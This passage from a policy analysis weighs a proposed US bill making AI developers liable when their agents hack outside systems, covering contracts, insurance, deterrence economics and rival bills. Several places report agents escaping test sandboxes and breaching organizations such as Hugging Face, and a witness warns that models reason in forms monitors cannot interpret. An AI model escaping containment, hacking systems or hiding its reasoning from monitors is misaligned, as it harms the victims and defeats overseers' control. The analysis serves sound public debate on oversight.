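- **A narrower indemnity.** The customer would cover claims caused by its own instructions or poor security, but not those caused by the provider's missing safeguards.
- **An indemnity from the provider.** The provider would cover outsiders' claims when its agent broke through limits that the customer had set correctly. lawandkoffee, in *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, expects harm to outsiders to produce the largest individual losses from agents.
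- **A higher cap for security incidents.** In the example, a cap of five years' fees would be $1 million, which is still only a quarter of the loss.
- **A promise of good industry practice.** Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, an article on English law, suggests that this could include testing before release, starting agents on tightly restricted tasks and recording incidents. Suppliers are usually unwilling to guarantee that an agent won't make mistakes.
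- **Logs and prompt warnings.** Alston & Bird advise companies to keep records of an agent's permissions, instructions and tool use. A customer may need the provider's help to get those records, and it should also hear quickly if the same agent has misbehaved elsewhere.
- **Control over new features.** The provider would have to ask before giving an agent new abilities or access.

Small businesses will usually have to accept the standard terms or choose another provider, whose terms may be much the same. They can still reduce the risk by checking their insurance and limiting the agent's access before they turn the agent on.

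## Whether liability would make agents safer, and whether the bill can pass

Contracts and insurance determine who pays after a hack, but Hawley and Murphy also want their bill to prevent hacks. When they announced it, Hawley said AI companies "will have every incentive to keep their products safe", according to MeriTalk. At the hearing a day earlier, he had predicted only that companies facing liability might pay "a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models.

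Both predictions assume that companies can reduce hacking by their agents, that they bear too little of its cost, and that liability would change what they do. Good evidence shows that companies could do more and that victims bear most of the cost. It is less clear how much liability would change the behavior of the richest companies.

### What companies can prevent

Ordinary precautions would stop many hacks. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House subcommittee on December 2 that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People designed the sandboxes, handed out the credentials and supervised the runs. Chilson and METR both partly blame companies for deliberately lowering their guardrails during tests. A company can keep a test machine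 off the internet even if it doesn't know how to train a model that never tries to escape.

Other hacks will be harder to prevent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the Senate hearing that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", according to Liu. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and Hobbhahn said they had no reliable way to monitor such a system.

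If precautions against dangerous agents don't work well, a company can still run fewer of them. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability encourages this, because the company pays for every accident. Negligence doesn't, because a company that takes reasonable care each time pays nothing, however much of the risky activity it does. The bill's developer test resembles negligence, so it would push OpenAI to build a better sandbox but give it little reason to consider whether it needed to run thousands of agents there.

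The law professor Gabriel Weil made a similar argument about AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He favors strict liability for the most dangerous systems, partly because courts deciding negligence cases tend to consider whether the company took particular precautions, not whether it should have built or released the system at all.

### How much of the cost companies bear

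AI companies already have some reasons to be careful. On September 28 OpenAI said it was holding back Astra 6.1, a model that had failed its internal safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). No liability law required OpenAI to do this. But the victim of a hack bears most of the cost and may never recover it.

To recover damages, the victim has to discover the hack, trace it to an AI company, decide to sue and win. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, and Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue OpenAI. Tracing a hack may also get harder. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of other agents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

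Suppose each hack costs its victims $10 million, but developers pay for only one in five. A developer then expects to pay $2 million per hack, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million to prevent one, even though this would save the victims $10 million. To correct this, courts would have to award $50 million in each case that victims won. In general, the right award is L/p, where L is the loss and p is the probability that the developer has to pay.

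The CFAA doesn't provide for punitive damages, and no account of the bill suggests that it would add them. The bill would instead raise p by removing the need to prove an intentional break-in. LawAI argued in a statement to senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal uses of AI.

### Whether liability would change what companies do

Damages for a typical hack would be small for a leading AI company. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion in late September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). At that rate, a $30 million judgment would equal less than four hours of revenue. The company might accept that cost rather than a delay that would let a competitor get ahead.

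Injunctions and prison terms could have more effect than financial penalties. A court order that stopped a company's hacking tests might delay its next model by months, and an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But as reported, the bill would put the engineers who work most closely with an agent at greater legal risk than the executives who set the schedule.

Research on medical malpractice gives little reason to expect that liability would make agents safer. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed it in *JAMA* in 2020 and found that most studies showed no significant link between a higher risk of lawsuits and better care. The comparison is imperfect because insurance usually pays claims against doctors, and their premiums often don't depend much on their own records. Small AI developers, and hospitals that run agents, might respond more strongly to liability because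 a single $4 million claim could ruin them.

Companies also need to know what the law expects. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argued that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent, enforceable or fair. A federal standard would help, but developers wouldn't know exactly what "reasonable safeguards" meant until courts had decided several cases.

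This evidence supports Hawley's prediction of "a little bit more attention" better than his claim about "every incentive". The bill would probably lead to better sandboxes and monitoring, but it would do less to slow a rich company that thought it was in a race.

### Harms larger than a company can pay

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $20 billion runs an agent that could cause $200 billion of damage, bankruptcy limits its loss to a tenth of the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

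Weil proposes making companies pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose one breach in a thousand would cause the $200 billion disaster, and the company couldn't pay $180 billion of that. A court would add a thousandth of the unpaid amount, about $180 million, to the damages for each ordinary breach.

A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and lawyers could dispute any estimate. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional.

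Weil would also require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large nuclear plant must have private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. Operators don't have to pay more than that, and Congress would decide whether to provide further compensation. The coverage applies even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault.

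The shared fund gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI companies might want something similar if they had to pay for one another's disasters.

A panel for congressional staff discussed applying this model to AI in October. According to Keith, experts there said insurers would struggle to price the risk because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. Insurance works best when policyholders have accidents at different times, but one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a day. Critics of Price-Anderson also consider its liability cap a subsidy, since it reduces operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. MeriTalk's summary of the Hawley-Murphy bill mentions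 no insurance requirement or liability cap.

### Competition with China

Several senators at the September hearing worried that restricting American companies would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, though she also supported stronger safeguards. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, stressed the need to stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". RedState applied the argument to the bill itself, warning that heavy liability would discourage AI development.

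Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. He is probably right, but China could control agents at home and still tolerate attacks on foreigners, or decline to make its companies pay for the damage.

A better reply is that the bill wouldn't require a pause. Developers could keep building more capable agents if they contained them properly, which might delay a company by a few weeks. American companies are also among the victims when agents escape, and the time they spend recovering doesn't help the United States compete.

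The objection is strongest for companies that supply models to other businesses. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants in the 1990s, after suppliers of the plastics used in them began to face much greater liability. Innovation in implants fell sharply, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers. Developers of open-weight models might similarly withdraw from the market if they feared liability for every modified copy. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI could then replace them, and American prosecutors would find it very hard to enforce the bill against the Chinese companies.

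### Whether companies would hide incidents

A company that reports an incident gives prosecutors evidence that it knew what its agents could do. The bill might therefore make companies more secretive, much as it might discourage some from testing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hearing that other developers could learn from incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so secrecy would be a serious drawback.

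However, companies already have reasons not to disclose incidents, and California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its own. A duty to report would address this more directly than leaving companies free from liability. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control in January.

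Congress could also reward disclosure. *Liability rules and standards*, by NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on communications policy, raised the possibility of a safe harbor, which would protect companies that disclose incidents from some liability. Similarly, pilots in the United States who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. Congress could keep reports of AI agent incidents out of court if companies file them promptly, while still letting victims prove the same facts with other evidence.

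### Rules before harm or payment after it

A lawsuit usually comes after someone is harmed, and money can't undo a death. Democrats at the hearing therefore focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, Roll Call reported. Andy Kim of New Jersey said Congress couldn't rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Hobbhahn recommended requiring evaluations inside companies while they develop and use their models, and preserving the models' written reasoning so people could inspect it.

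Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, promoted a 2025 bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI before release. Developers that skipped the testing program would face fines of $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The magazine opposed the bill and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

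Hawley is that bill's lead sponsor, so he evidently doesn't think liability is enough on its own. Shavell's work supports combining liability with regulation. In a 1984 article, he argued that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability works better when companies know more about the risks than the government does. All of these conditions apply to hacking by AI agents.

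Rules can also become outdated while they are being written, a problem that liability partly avoids. At the December hearing, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but it also supports a general duty to use reasonable safeguards, which courts could apply to whatever agents existed at the time.

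Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues compare AI systems to animals under medieval English law. Owners were responsible for their dangerous dogs, but people killed wolves, which nobody could control. By the same logic, liability suits an agent that its developer can restrain, but an agent that nobody can restrain shouldn't be running.

### Whether existing law is enough

Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress passed new ones, and he mentioned the CFAA and laws against fraud and theft. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that subcommittee members indicated current law might be adequate. Chilson urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work", particularly through the Federal Trade Commission.

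The CFAA is a poor example for this argument because it generally applies only to intentional break-ins. The FTC's powers are more useful, but the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Victims would still have to rely mainly on state negligence law, where results are unpredictable.

Chilson's position overlaps with Hawley's. He told the subcommittee that the law can require companies running agents to use "reasonable care" and hold them responsible if they don't. The bill would impose a similar duty on developers. The two mainly disagree about whether current law already does this well enough and whether prosecutors should be able to enforce the duty.

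### The White House commitments

President Trump prefers to let companies regulate themselves. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to four measures:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
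- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the others and make sure the company fixes problems

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies therefore accepted much the same goal as the bill two days before the senators announced it.

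Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "police themselves". According to Krishnan, Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could stop being morally bound. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit noted that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the accord as companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than grading only their own.

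The accord could still have legal effects. If a signatory left its test machines open to the internet, the FTC might argue that its public promise was deceptive. A court applying the bill could also treat the four measures as evidence of what reasonable safeguards include. The accord also says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law.

### Responses to the bill

OpenAI has avoided taking a public position on Hawley's plan. Its spokesperson told Roll Call that the company looked forward to working "constructively and proactively" with him on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". That statement leaves OpenAI free to support testing or reporting rules while opposing liability.

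Few outside groups seem to have commented on the bill. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), but that is different from supporting criminal liability. No major civil-liberties organization seems to have commented on the bill either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued for years that the CFAA is too broad and its penalties too harsh, so it would probably have concerns about extending that law to people who never meant to break in.

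### Rival bills

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The draft covers more than hacking. According to National Law Review, it would let people sue a developer if its AI harmed them by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do. As summarized, liability would depend on the AI's conduct, so a developer might have to pay even if its safeguards were reasonable. In civil cases, that would give developers a stronger incentive to make agents safer than the Hawley-Murphy bill would, although the summary doesn't mention criminal penalties.

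The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is meant to stop dangerous models rather than assign blame afterward. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Possible triggers include loss of control, at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill would cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally only models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. The Hawley-Murphy bill, as reported, has no such thresholds, so it could apply to a start-up or a hobbyist.

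The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model liability bill that would void any contract between businesses that shifts a leading developer's liability onto someone else. The Hawley-Murphy bill seems to overlook such contracts.

### The bill's chances

The Hawley-Murphy bill will almost certainly fail in the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. RedState wrote in October that it was already too late for a proposal like this one. Hawley and Murphy haven't announced a plan to reintroduce the bill, but both senators' terms run until 2031, and reintroducing it would take little effort.

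The midterm elections improved the bill's chances. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and will control the Senate 56 to 44, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters gave significant weight to AI and data centers when choosing a candidate. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cited Hawley's proposal as a sign that Democrats could find Republican allies.

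Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans, presumably including Hawley. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

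Democrats may also have priorities other than liability. Johnson reported on December 2 that House Democrats were promising investigations and new restrictions on AI companies, but the bills he described dealt mainly with security, reporting and outside testing. One of these, the SAFE AI Act, already has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants enforceable standards, audits before release and incident reports. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take over, which will make it harder for him to keep attention on liability.

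The bill is therefore unlikely to become law on its own while Trump is president. Its supporters might do better to attach parts of it to legislation Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. The civil provisions would probably be easier to include than prison terms for people who never intended a hack. A much worse incident could change the politics quickly, particularly if an agent shut down a hospital and patients died.

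Letting state attorneys general sue may appeal to Democrats, who won those offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. The new attorneys general can already sue under state law, so they won't have to wait for Congress.
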